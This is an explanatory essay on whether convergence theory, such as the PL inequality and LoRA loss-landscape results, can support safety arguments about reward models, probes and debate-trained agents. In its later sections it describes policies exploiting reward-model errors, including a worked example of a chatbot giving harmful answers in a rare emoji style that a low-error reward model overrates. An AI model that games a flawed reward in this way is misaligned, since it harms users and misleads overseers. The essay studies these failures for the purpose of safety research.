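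Jang and colleagues tested this by training the linearised model on six language tasks, each with 32 examples and two outputs per example. KN is then 64, so rank 11 is sufficient. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same training loss, but lower ranks took longer. Because only the linearised model was trained, the experiments don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning stays close to that approximation. For 82,000 preference pairs with one score gap each, the required rank is 405. Typical LoRA ranks are 4, 8 and 16, and rank 16 satisfies the condition for at most 135 pairs.

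Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, dropped the linear approximation. They assume that full fine-tuning has a global minimiser X* whose rank is no higher than the LoRA rank. They also assume that the loss has curvature between a positive m and a finite M among low-rank updates within some distance of X*. The lower bound means the gradient pulls updates back towards X* at least as strongly as a parabola with curvature m would.

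If 2m > M, every point in that region with zero gradient and no downward curvature is a global minimum. Otherwise, bad solutions can exist, but they must use the full LoRA rank and lie far from X*. A developer could notice such a failure from the unusual size and rank of the update, so Kim and colleagues say training "fails loudly". They argue that starting at zero and using weight decay make this outcome unlikely, but they don't prove that training avoids it.

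They tested the assumptions by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base to classify the sentiment of film reviews and a vision transformer to classify images. They estimated the curvature bounds from 1,000 random samples at each rank:

| LoRA rank | Lower bound m | Upper bound M | M/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.049 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 0.054 | 18.7 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.073 | 321 |
| 64 | −0.0445 | 0.337 | Assumption fails |

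At every rank where the assumption held, M was more than twice m, so the theorem doesn't rule out bad solutions. Random samples can miss the worst case, so the true m may be lower than the estimates, or even negative.

The evidence for a low-rank minimiser is partly circular. Kim and colleagues measured the rank of the solutions that full fine-tuning found, which is the rank of a global minimiser only if full fine-tuning reached one. The rank also depended heavily on weight decay. On the sentiment task it was 749 without decay, 107 with decay of 0.001 and 5 with decay of 0.005. They write that decay of at least 0.001 brings the rank below typical LoRA ranks, but 107 is above those ranks.

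Training from the usual zero start succeeded on the sentiment task. A large random start led to a solution with a high rank, a large norm and poor test accuracy, as the theorem predicts for failures. Smaller random starts did not fail.

The two theorems are hard to use together on a large dataset. Jang and colleagues' theorem would require rank 405 for NVIDIA's preference pairs, while the curvature assumption of Kim and colleagues already failed at rank 64 in their own tests. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) addresses part of this conflict. Under its assumptions, cross-entropy has no bad local minima if the rank is far enough above that of the target solution, and the required margin depends on a constant calculated for the fine-tuning data. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) proves that low-rank global minimisers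 exist when an update can affect the loss only through a limited number of dimensions, but their existence doesn't show that training finds them.

### Retraining on newly found failures

Developers look for inputs that a classifier gets wrong and can add them to its training data. Anthropic says automated red-teaming could provide better data. Each addition changes the average loss that training minimises, so the old global minimiser generally does not minimise the new loss.

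For a linear probe with weight decay, the developer can calculate in advance a limit on how far adding new examples will leave the old weights from the minimum loss. Suppose the new examples make up a fraction q of the enlarged dataset, and no activation vector is longer than 1. At the old minimiser, the gradient of the new loss has length at most 2q, so the loss there is at most 2q²/α above its new minimum. With q = 0.01 and α = 0.01, that limit is 0.02, and about 250 further steps bring the loss to within a millionth of its new minimum.

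The gap can be small even if the probe hasn't learned the new cases. If the new failures are 1% of the data and each has a loss of 2, they add only 0.02 to the average loss, although the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.14. A developer can give these examples more weight, but this changes the loss again.

Retraining a probe on its failures may never eliminate them, even if every round reaches its global minimum. In the example where a prompt is harmful when exactly one of two activations is 1, no linear probe classifies all four combinations correctly. Adding copies of a misclassified prompt to the training data can correct that error, but the probe will then misclassify at least one other combination.

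For a fine-tuned language model, even the guarantee for a single round is harder to re-establish after new failures are added to the training data. Local theorems require a low starting loss, but the model does badly on these failures. With LoRA, the new data also change X* and the curvature bounds, so the developer has to check both again. If training continues from the old adapter, it no longer starts at zero, which weakens the argument that it will avoid bad solutions. Merging the old adapter into the frozen weights and starting a new one restores the zero start, but the assumptions then have to hold around a different model.

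## Does real training behave as the inequality predicts?

In small networks, the loss can fall exponentially for hundreds of training steps, much as the PL inequality predicts. For one language model, however, the estimated PL constant was so small that the guarantee would be useless in practice. Such estimates can't prove the inequality, because they cover only the points that training visits. Practical training also differs from the setting of the theorems, because its steps are often too long for the proof, its gradients are noisy, and it may stop after a single pass through the data.

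### Estimates of the PL constant

Aich and colleagues tested their theorem on about 12,000 images of handwritten 3s and 8s. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 units by plain gradient descent on the squared error, using every image at every step. Along the way they computed

ρ = ‖∇f‖² / (2(f − f_end))

where f_end, the loss at the end of the run, stands in for the unknown minimum. If f_end were the minimum, the PL inequality would require ρ to be at least μ. Between steps 20 and 200, ρ never fell below 6.87, and the loss gap shrank by about 1.5% per step.

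These two results are nearly the same measurement, so the ratio adds little to what the loss curve already shows. A short step of size η lowers the loss by about η‖∇f‖², which is 2ηρ times the gap. With η = 0.001 and ρ = 6.87, each step closes about 1.4% of the gap.

The theorem accounts for very little of this speed. Aich and colleagues divide the tangent kernel by the number of examples and compute its smallest eigenvalue on 100 of the images. This eigenvalue fell from 0.079 to 0.062 early in training and then hardly changed, so they compare ρ with a theoretical constant of about 0.06. But adding examples can't raise the smallest eigenvalue of the undivided kernel, and the divisor for the full dataset is 11,982 instead of 100, so the theorem's constant is at most about 0.0005. That is more than 10,000 times smaller than the measured ratio. With that constant, the theorem would guarantee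 closing only about 0.01% of the gap in 250 steps.

They also varied the width and the step size:

| Width | Step size | Fall in smallest eigenvalue | Lowest ρ, steps 20 to 200 | Distance moved | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 3% | 5.1 | 0.15 | 0.066 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 22% | 6.9 | 0.17 | 0.049 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 83% | 4.6 | 1.87 | 0.065 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 26% | 14.4 | 0.16 | 0.053 |

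In the third run, the parameters moved about ten times as far as in the others, and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue lost most of its value. Halving the step size kept the parameters close to their initial values. The third run still reached about the same loss as the narrowest network, so training worked even though the parameters left the region that the theorem describes.

A convolutional network with 736,000 parameters gave similar results on 25,000 small photographs. It trained on random batches with momentum, and ρ stayed above about 7 between passes 20 and 180 in all three runs. Computing the kernel required too much computation at that size, and Aich and colleagues call its behaviour in practical convolutional networks and transformers an open question.

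The values of the PL constant μ were far lower for the language model. In *Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization*, Islamov, Ajroldi and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on two standard text collections. They found that a μ compatible with the training path would have to be around 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. With a step size of 1, the inequality would then guarantee only that the loss gap halves every 7 to 70 million steps, but the model trained much faster. The LSTM and image-network figures aren't directly comparable, because rescaling the parameters changes μ.

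### Why a high ratio doesn't prove the inequality

The PL inequality has to hold at every point of a region, so the lowest ratio along a training path is only an upper limit on μ. Even if that ratio is high, it could be lower a short distance from the path, where a different random start or batch order might lead.

Using the final loss as the minimum further weakens the evidence. The true minimum can't be higher than the final loss, so the true gap is at least as large as the measured gap, and the true ratio is no larger than the measured ratio. In the 512-unit network, the loss was still 0.049 at the end of training. If the kernel on the full dataset was positive, as the theorem requires, the gradient at that point wasn't zero, so training hadn't reached a minimum.

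A run can pass this test while converging to a minimum that isn't global. On the earlier example x⁴/4 − x³/3 − x², gradient descent with small steps from x = −0.5 converges to the local minimum at x = −1. When the gap is measured from the final value, ρ rises from 0.87 to 3 and the gap shrinks exponentially. But the final value is 2.25 above the global minimum, and the inequality fails at x = −1 for every positive μ.

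Islamov and colleagues also show the inequality failing on a half-space problem, which involves separating two classes of points with a plane. When they trained a model on it using a non-convex loss, the gradient shrank to zero while the loss was still large.

They propose a condition that permits saddles and local minima. Let f_i be the loss on example i, f_i* its lowest value when that example is considered alone, and x_p a global minimiser of the average loss closest to x. For some constants α > β > 0, every example has to satisfy

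∇f_i(x)·(x − x_p) ≥ α(f_i(x) − f_i(x_p)) − β(f_i(x) − f_i*)

They prove this for a two-layer ReLU network with logistic loss and weight decay, in any bounded region that contains the minimisers. The proof doesn't require a wide network. By contrast, they put the weakest known width requirement for PL-type guarantees at about n^(3/2) units for n examples, which is about 23 million for 82,000 preference pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

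The price is a weaker conclusion. Averaging the condition over all examples at a critical point gives

f(x) − f* ≤ β/(α − β) × (f* − average of the f_i*)

If one parameter setting minimizes the loss on every example, the right side of the inequality is zero and every critical point is a global minimum. Contradictory labels make the right side positive, and the inequality then no longer rules out training stopping at a poor local minimum.

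### Do the steps point towards the end of training?

Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*, examined the direction of the gradient as well as its length. They trained each network twice in the same way, first to find the final weights w* and then to compare each minibatch gradient G with them. At weights w, they computed

G·(w − w*) / ‖w − w*‖² and ‖G‖ / ‖w − w*‖

If the first quantity is always at least a > 0 and the second at most b, each step of size a/b² multiplies the squared distance to w* by at most 1 − a²/b². If the lower bound a holds for the full gradient and w* is a global minimiser, the PL inequality also holds with μ = a²/L. This is because the gradient has length at least a‖w − w*‖, while smoothness limits the loss gap to (L/2)‖w − w*‖².

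The first quantity divided by the second is the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to the final weights:

| Network and data | Cosine during most of training | Negative values |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.0075 to 0.02 | None |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | Above 0.0018 | Very few |
| Transformer, WikiText-2 text | Above 0.05 | None |

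With the best step size, halving the remaining distance would take about 550 steps at a cosine of 0.05 and about 14,000 at a cosine of 0.01.

However, w* is the point where training ended, so some agreement is inevitable. Guille-Escuret and colleagues calculate that a random walk in a very high-dimensional space also has a positive cosine, of about 1/√k when k steps remain. With 10,000 steps left, the cosine is about 0.01, within the range for CIFAR-10. They point out that a random walk's cosine rises near the end, whereas the networks' cosines were almost constant for most of training. Two artificial functions they tested also produced negative cosines. The constancy is therefore better evidence of a simple landscape than the positive sign.

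Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, got less favourable results when they used the final weights of a previous run as the reference point x*. They summed ∇f(x)·(x − x*) over all steps and divided by the sum of the loss gaps, a ratio that is at least 1 for convex functions. It stayed above 0.5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for the language model BERT. For GPT-2 it was negative, so the downhill direction on average pointed away from the earlier run's final weights. In Islamov and colleagues' LSTM, the downhill direction early in training pointed away from the final weights of that same run.

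These negative results count against the idea that training moves steadily towards its endpoint, at least for some language models. They don't refute the PL inequality, which is a weaker condition that restricts only the length of the gradient.

### Training at the edge of stability

Even where the PL inequality holds, the convergence proof needs a step size η below 2/L, where L is an upper bound on the loss's curvature. Tran and colleagues describe experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in which gradient descent on CIFAR-10 came to violate this condition as training progressed. The loss's largest curvature rose to a level inversely proportional to the step size, about 2/η for plain gradient descent, and then hovered there. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

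Tran and colleagues saw a similar pattern in most of their larger runs with a constant step size, using an estimate of the curvature that takes less computation. When a schedule reduced the step size, the estimated curvature rose, in many cases to between 1,000 and 1,000,000. A smaller step may therefore not restore the condition for long.

At the edge of stability, the guarantee disappears for every value of μ. It relies on each step multiplying the loss gap by a factor less than 1, and there the upper bound on that factor rises to 1.

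Training can still reach a global minimum when the step size is too large for the theorem to apply. For the two-layer network with loss ½(ab − 1)², start at a = 3 and b = 0.34, where the loss is only 0.0002 and the local PL inequality holds with μ = 1. The largest curvature there is about 9, so the limit on the step size is about 0.22. With a step size of 0.3, gradient descent repeatedly overshoots the minima and the loss climbs to about 2.2 after nine steps, roughly 11,000 times its initial value, even though the inequality with μ = 1 holds at every point the run visits. The loss then falls below 0.00001 by step 14, near a = 1.7 and b = 0.6, where the curvature is only about 3, and the run ends at a global minimum.

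Tran and colleagues also checked more directly whether training matches the usual proof. After each step, they used a fresh minibatch to compute the inner product of that step with the gradient at the new point. Standard analyses imply that this product is negative on average, meaning that the loss is still falling in the direction of the step. The average was positive in every deep-learning run except GPT-2 on the Pile dataset, and it became positive for GPT-2 too when they shuffled the data or switched to another dataset.

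The optimiser can still make progress when the value is positive. On the parabola (L/2)x², the value is positive for every step size between 1/L and 2/L, because each step overshoots the minimum but still lands closer to it. Tran and colleagues suggest that the optimiser is bouncing between the walls of a narrow ravine, and note that most analyses of noisy gradient descent rely on negative values.

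### Minibatches, Adam and Muon

*Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition* (An and Lu, 2023) extends Chatterjee's theorem to random minibatches. Like the original theorem, it requires the inequality to hold in a ball around the starting point. It also requires the loss to stay above some positive level near the edge of that ball, and the variance of the gradient noise to shrink in proportion to the loss. If the initial loss is small enough, training stays in the ball and converges exponentially to zero loss, with probability as close to 1 as desired.

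The guaranteed speed is much lower than for plain gradient descent. At the largest step size the theorem allows, the loss gap shrinks by a fraction smaller than (μ/L)²/2 per step, compared with μ/L for gradient descent. If μ/L is 0.001, halving the gap takes at least about 1.6 million steps instead of about 700. Part of this difference is an artefact of the proof, since the same step-size limit applies even without noise.

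The noise assumption excludes reward models trained on contradictory labels. If two annotators disagree about a pair, the gradients from their labels cancel in the average at the minimum, but a batch with only one of the two labels still has a nonzero gradient. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also saw minibatch gradients stay large to the end of training on ImageNet and WikiText-2, where the networks did not fit all the data.

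An and Lu argue that bounding the size of the noise isn't enough to keep training in the ball, and construct a case where it leaves with probability 1. But they rotate every random push to point in the same direction, so the noise no longer averages to zero as minibatch noise does. Their example therefore doesn't show that minibatch noise would drive training out of the ball.

AdamW, the optimiser that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind used, also rescales each step separately for every parameter, which changes the step's direction. If the scales were fixed and the largest were 1,000 times the smallest, the descent proof would still work, but its guaranteed rate would be μ/L divided by 1,000. People use these scales because good ones can make training much faster, and this worst-case calculation doesn't include that benefit. It also leaves out AdamW's momentum and the way its scales change during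 training.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a unit and gives its update equal strength in every direction that the gradient matrix covers. In a 2026 dissertation, Shulgin (2026), in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, analyses a family of such methods under a layer-wise PL condition:

sum over layers of ‖∇ᵢf‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f*)

Here ∇ᵢf is the gradient for layer i, and its length can be measured differently in each layer. Muon uses the sum of the gradient matrix's singular values. This sum is never smaller than the ordinary length, so the ordinary PL inequality implies the layer-wise one with the same μ. Both inequalities fail at any critical point that isn't a global minimum.

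Shulgin assumes this condition and doesn't test it on a network. With full gradients and a fixed limit on each layer's curvature, the number of steps needed to bring the gap below ε grows as log(1/ε). If the limit can rise with the size of the layer's gradient, the guaranteed number grows as 1/ε, so exponential convergence is no longer guaranteed. Shulgin's measurements on NanoGPT, a small language model, fit a rising limit better than the fixed one used to guarantee exponential convergence.

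### One pass through the preference data

A convergence theorem describes what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, but NVIDIA trained its reward model for only about 320 steps. To guarantee closing 99% of the loss gap in that time, a theorem would have to show that each step removes at least 1.4% of the remaining gap. The small network that classified 3s and 8s converged at about that rate, but the constant from its theorem was thousands of times too small to guarantee it.

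Training for one pass also changes which loss has to satisfy the inequality. Each batch is new to the network, so its gradient estimates the gradient of the expected loss over all the pairs the developers might have collected. Further passes would reduce the loss on the pairs they did collect. A PL inequality for this training loss applies to repeated passes over a fixed dataset. A single pass would need a PL inequality for the expected loss, which the tangent-kernel argument can't establish.

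The training loss and the expected loss can have very different minima when annotators disagree. If any two annotators agree on a pair 75% of the time, and every pair is equally contested, then about 85% of annotators prefer the more popular response, and no reward model can have an expected loss below about 0.42. Yet if the training data contain one label for each pair and no response appears twice, a sufficiently flexible network can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, but only by fitting the roughly 15% of labels that go against the majority.

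The open reward model that Revel and colleagues examined was far from such a fit. It misranked 26% of the Anthropic pairs in its training data, and each misranked pair has a loss of at least 0.69, so its average loss on the Anthropic pairs was at least 0.18. In the example with 75% agreement, even a model that always chose the more popular response would disagree with 15% of the labels, so disagreement at that level would account for more than half of the 26% error rate.

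NVIDIA's team stopped training early because longer schedules gave worse results, so a theorem about the limit of training describes a longer run than the one they chose. The limit matters more for Google DeepMind's probes, which trained for 1,000 passes over the data with little or no overfitting on familiar kinds of prompts.

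## What would reaching the global minimum say about a reward model?

If a PL guarantee held and training ran long enough, the developer would know that no other parameter setting fits the training comparisons noticeably better. That alone would not show that the labels were right or that the model scores new kinds of responses well.

### Where convergence enters a safety argument

According to a view attributed to Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI safety theory should establish what a training procedure produces given enough data, computing power and time. Experiments should check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice, including whether learning has converged. A PL guarantee with a known constant would make convergence much easier to check, because the developer could use the same stopping test as for a linear probe.

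Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving co-wrote, show where such a result would fit. They outline an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company is safe to use. Developers train the agent by having two AI systems debate, while a simulated human judge decides who wins. The argument rests on four claims:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing its policy.
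- At such an equilibrium, the agent rarely makes mistakes.
- Its error rate stays low during deployment.
- A low error rate can't lead to unacceptable harm.

Convergence matters for the first claim. Little improvement from further training suggests a local equilibrium, but gradient descent may be stuck in a local minimum. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence against this, but that learning theory might provide some. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* asks whether theory can detect when a model is at a local minimum.

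The PL inequality doesn't fit debate itself very well, because each debater's update changes the other's objective. It fits the simulated judge better, since the judge acts as a reward model. But the safety argument depends on a limit on the judge's systematic errors in actual debates, and a low training loss doesn't provide one.

The value of convergence also depends on whether the limit is safe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving, now at the research organisation Resolution, says that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that using AI systems to help supervise stronger ones would work at scale.

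### The guarantee holds for wrong labels too

Suppose a software bug swaps the preferred and rejected responses in half the training pairs. Each swap reverses the sign of one row of slopes, which changes the signs of some entries in the tangent kernel but none of its eigenvalues. If every response starts with the same score, the initial loss is also unchanged. A theorem that uses only the initial loss and the kernel's eigenvalues around the starting point therefore guarantees convergence at the same rate with or without the bug. The same is true if the bug swaps every pair, in which case the finished reward model ranks all of them backwards.

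Image classifiers can also reach low training error whether or not their labels are correct. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones and kept the training settings unchanged, and the networks still fitted the labels perfectly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they did so whatever fraction of the labels was random, while the error on new images rose towards 90%, the level of random guessing, as that fraction grew. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same networks achieve low error on new images when the labels are correct. Low training error therefore doesn't show whether a network will do well on new images.

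Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgement to average out during training, and worry mainly about systematic ones. But a network that reaches zero loss on a dataset with one label per pair has reproduced every random error in the labels, which is one reason to stop training early.

### Two reward functions with the same loss

Suppose a reward model gives a response a points for being correct and b points for being long. In every training pair, the preferred response is both correct and long, and the rejected one is neither. The score gap is then a + b, and the squared loss with a target gap of 1 is

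½(a + b − 1)²

This loss satisfies the PL inequality everywhere with μ = 2. Its global minimisers form the line a + b = 1, which includes two very different reward functions:

| Reward function | Gap on the training pairs | Score for a short, correct answer | Score for a long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient descent always changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If training starts at a = 0 and b = 0.2, it ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, and the model scores the long, wrong answer higher. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't change this. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss also changes a and b by equal amounts, so it has the same problem.

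In practice, a reward model's starting point comes largely from pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the 25 reward models correctly ranked an average of 69.2% of new pairs from a helpfulness dataset, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points.

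These reward models disagreed much more about which response was best. Given 16 responses to a prompt, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first more than half the time. Near-ties could explain some of this, but each reward model also scored another's top-ranked responses significantly lower when the two came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. Disagreement grew when the researchers trained a language model against one of the reward models.

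Eisenstein and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out pairs, so their reward models were not necessarily global minimisers of the training loss. The result is still relevant because reward models with similar accuracy on new pairs of the kind they were trained on disagreed elsewhere. Combining the scores of several reward models helped, but they all shared some errors. For example, language models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Agreement between reward models is therefore limited evidence that they are right.

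Disagreement can also come from incomplete training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models based on Gemma-2B-IT and trained on the same data. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged above 4, and the score gaps between responses also varied substantially. The ten models had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, which suggests that each trained a separate linear layer on shared, frozen features. The logistic loss is convex for such layers. If the loss had a minimum at finite weights, fully trained models would at least agree on the score gaps in their training pairs, so some of the variation may come from stopping early. A convergence guarantee would help separate the two causes.

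### What the inequality implies about new data

Under some conditions, the PL inequality does limit the error on new examples. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, study stability, which measures how much the trained model changes when one training example changes. Suppose that, for every possible training set, the average loss satisfies the inequality with the same constant μ. Suppose also that the gradient of a single example's loss never has length above G. If training reaches a global minimiser, then removing one of n examples changes the expected loss on that example by at most

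2G² / (μ(n − 1))

At a global minimiser for the smaller dataset, the gradients of the remaining examples cancel, so the gradient of the full average loss comes only from the removed example and has length at most G/n. By the PL inequality, the full loss is then within G²/(2μn²) of its minimum. Each example makes up 1/n of the average, so its own loss can change by about n times that amount. The same argument in the other direction gives a similar term. If training stops with the loss ε above its minimum, the bound gains a term proportional to G√(ε/μ).

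The bound shrinks as the dataset grows only if μ doesn't shrink as quickly. For a network with squared error, the tangent kernel gives μ = λ_min/n for the average loss, where λ_min is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. The bound is then larger than 2G²/λ_min. Since adding examples can't raise λ_min, more data can't bring the bound below this level.

Suppose, for example, that a linear reward model trains on n pairs whose feature differences have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The target gap for each pair is 1, and all weights start at zero. Training on all n pairs fits them perfectly. If the developer removes one pair, training never moves the weights in that pair's direction, so the predicted gap for that pair stays at zero and its loss is ½, however large n is.

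A kernel guarantee can't by itself ensure good performance on new data, because it applies equally to labels chosen by coin flips, and no training method can predict coin flips for new examples. Ensuring good performance therefore requires a further assumption about the data or about which minimiser training selects. Charles and Papailiopoulos note that global minimisers of one loss may perform differently on new data.

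For a linear probe with weight decay, μ equals the decay strength α regardless of dataset size. The minimiser is also unique, which meets an extra condition required by a stronger version of the theorem. Charles and Papailiopoulos call this condition extremely strict and say that it generally fails when there are infinitely many minimisers. With α = 0.01, activation vectors no longer than 1 and 70,000 examples, the stronger version bounds the expected difference between training loss and loss on new data at about 0.004.

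This applies only to new examples from the same source, with labels from the same process. If the labels are systematically wrong, the theorem implies that the probe will repeat those mistakes on new examples.

### Low error and high regret

The distribution of a reward model's inputs changes because the policy, the model trained against it, shifts towards whatever responses score highest. In a summary of a conference paper, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) analyse when a low average error is enough to prevent harm from this shift. They measure harm by regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

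They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit. Any distribution that gives every possible response some probability is safe for a small enough ε. But their theorem requires an ε proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and they show that this requirement can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. They consider achieving such a low error infeasible for language models, which have an enormous number of possible responses.

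Their main negative result is that, for a fixed ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret above the limit and gives only responses whose combined probability in the data is below ε. A reward model can then be badly wrong about those responses and still have a low average error.

Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose this style makes up one in a million training responses, and the true reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for a harmful answer. A reward model that is right about everything else but gives this style a score of 2 has an average error of 0.000002. The policy that maximises the reward model's scores always gives the harmful answer in this style, so the policy's regret is 1.

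If the 164,000 responses in 82,000 preference pairs were independent draws from this distribution, there would be an 85% chance that none used the emoji style. If none did, the faulty reward model could have exactly the same training loss as a correct one, and both could be global minimisers.

Collecting different data may not solve the problem. If there are 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of 1% or less. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is then safe for ε = 0.01.

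### When a penalty on the policy helps

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the language model before this stage of training. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently accurate reward model, the penalised policy has lower regret than the reference policy. The result requires that the data give every response some probability, that the penalty be lowest at the reference policy, and that the reference policy not already be optimal for the true reward minus the penalty. As before, the required accuracy may be unattainable.

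The KL penalty can fail if the reward model's error is large enough to outweigh it. Suppose the reference policy uses the emoji style with a probability of one in a million and otherwise refuses. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/λ), where λ is the penalty's strength, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Penalty strength λ | Score for the harmful style | Average error of the reward model | Probability of the harmful style |
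|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.000002 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.000003 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.000003 | 0.0007% |

A stronger penalty prevents the failure in this example, but it also limits how much the policy can improve, and a high enough score overcomes a penalty of any fixed strength. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for training on human preferences with a KL penalty. Data from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has a response that is bad enough and unlikely enough under that policy. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

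These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not that training would find it. The researchers call them weak evidence about current methods. A PL guarantee wouldn't settle whether training finds such a model.

Buhl and colleagues handle the shift by continuing to train during deployment, using debates about the agent's new answers and actions. The new data cover what the agent does in deployment, but each update needs its own evidence of convergence. They also restrict their argument to settings where a few mistakes can't cause serious harm, because the argument limits only the average error rate.

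### The policy has its own landscape

Training the policy is a separate optimisation problem. The reward model's parameters are fixed, and the developer adjusts the policy's parameters to maximise its expected score minus the penalty. A PL inequality for the reward model's loss doesn't imply one for this objective.

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, and picks the better one with probability p = σ(z), where z is the policy's only parameter. If their scores differ by g, and there is no penalty, the slope of the expected score is p(1 − p)g. The gap to the best possible expected score is (1 − p)g. Half the squared slope divided by the gap is therefore

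½p²(1 − p)g

This ratio tends to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so the global PL inequality fails even when the reward model is perfect. At p = 0.001 and g = 1, it is about 0.0000005. The ratio is also proportional to g, so training is slow from any starting point if the reward model ranks the responses correctly but barely separates their scores.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to language models. It defines reward variance, for a given prompt, as the variance of the reward model's score over the policy's responses. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently generated responses. A reward model can have perfect accuracy, ranking every pair correctly, and still have a reward variance close to zero.

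They prove that the time gradient flow needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

This holds for both the reward model's own scores and the true reward. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long, other things being equal. When the variance is low, the gradient and the higher derivatives are small, and the small higher derivatives keep the gradient from growing quickly during training.

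For a policy with one adjustable number per response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good response much higher than all the others.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training the language model Pythia-2.8B against several reward models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for the true reward. Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth kept ArmoRM's rankings but reduced the differences between its scores. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

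| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's responses for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| For 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| For 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| For 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| For 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

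After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the score used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in the true reward. The perfectly accurate model with compressed scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's scores.

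The negative correlation depends partly on including the compressed model, which the researchers built to have low variance. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall, as the policy exploited their errors.

The table also shows that a good fit to one dataset reveals little about the scores that matter for the policy. The reward model trained only on existing responses was the most accurate of the five on that kind of data, but had the lowest accuracy and the lowest variance on the policy's own responses. Multiplying all its scores by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold, but Razin and colleagues warn that artificially inflating the variance can cause problems.

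Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one language model and badly for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, the reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between language models. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest increases in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, these increases didn't lead to a higher true reward.
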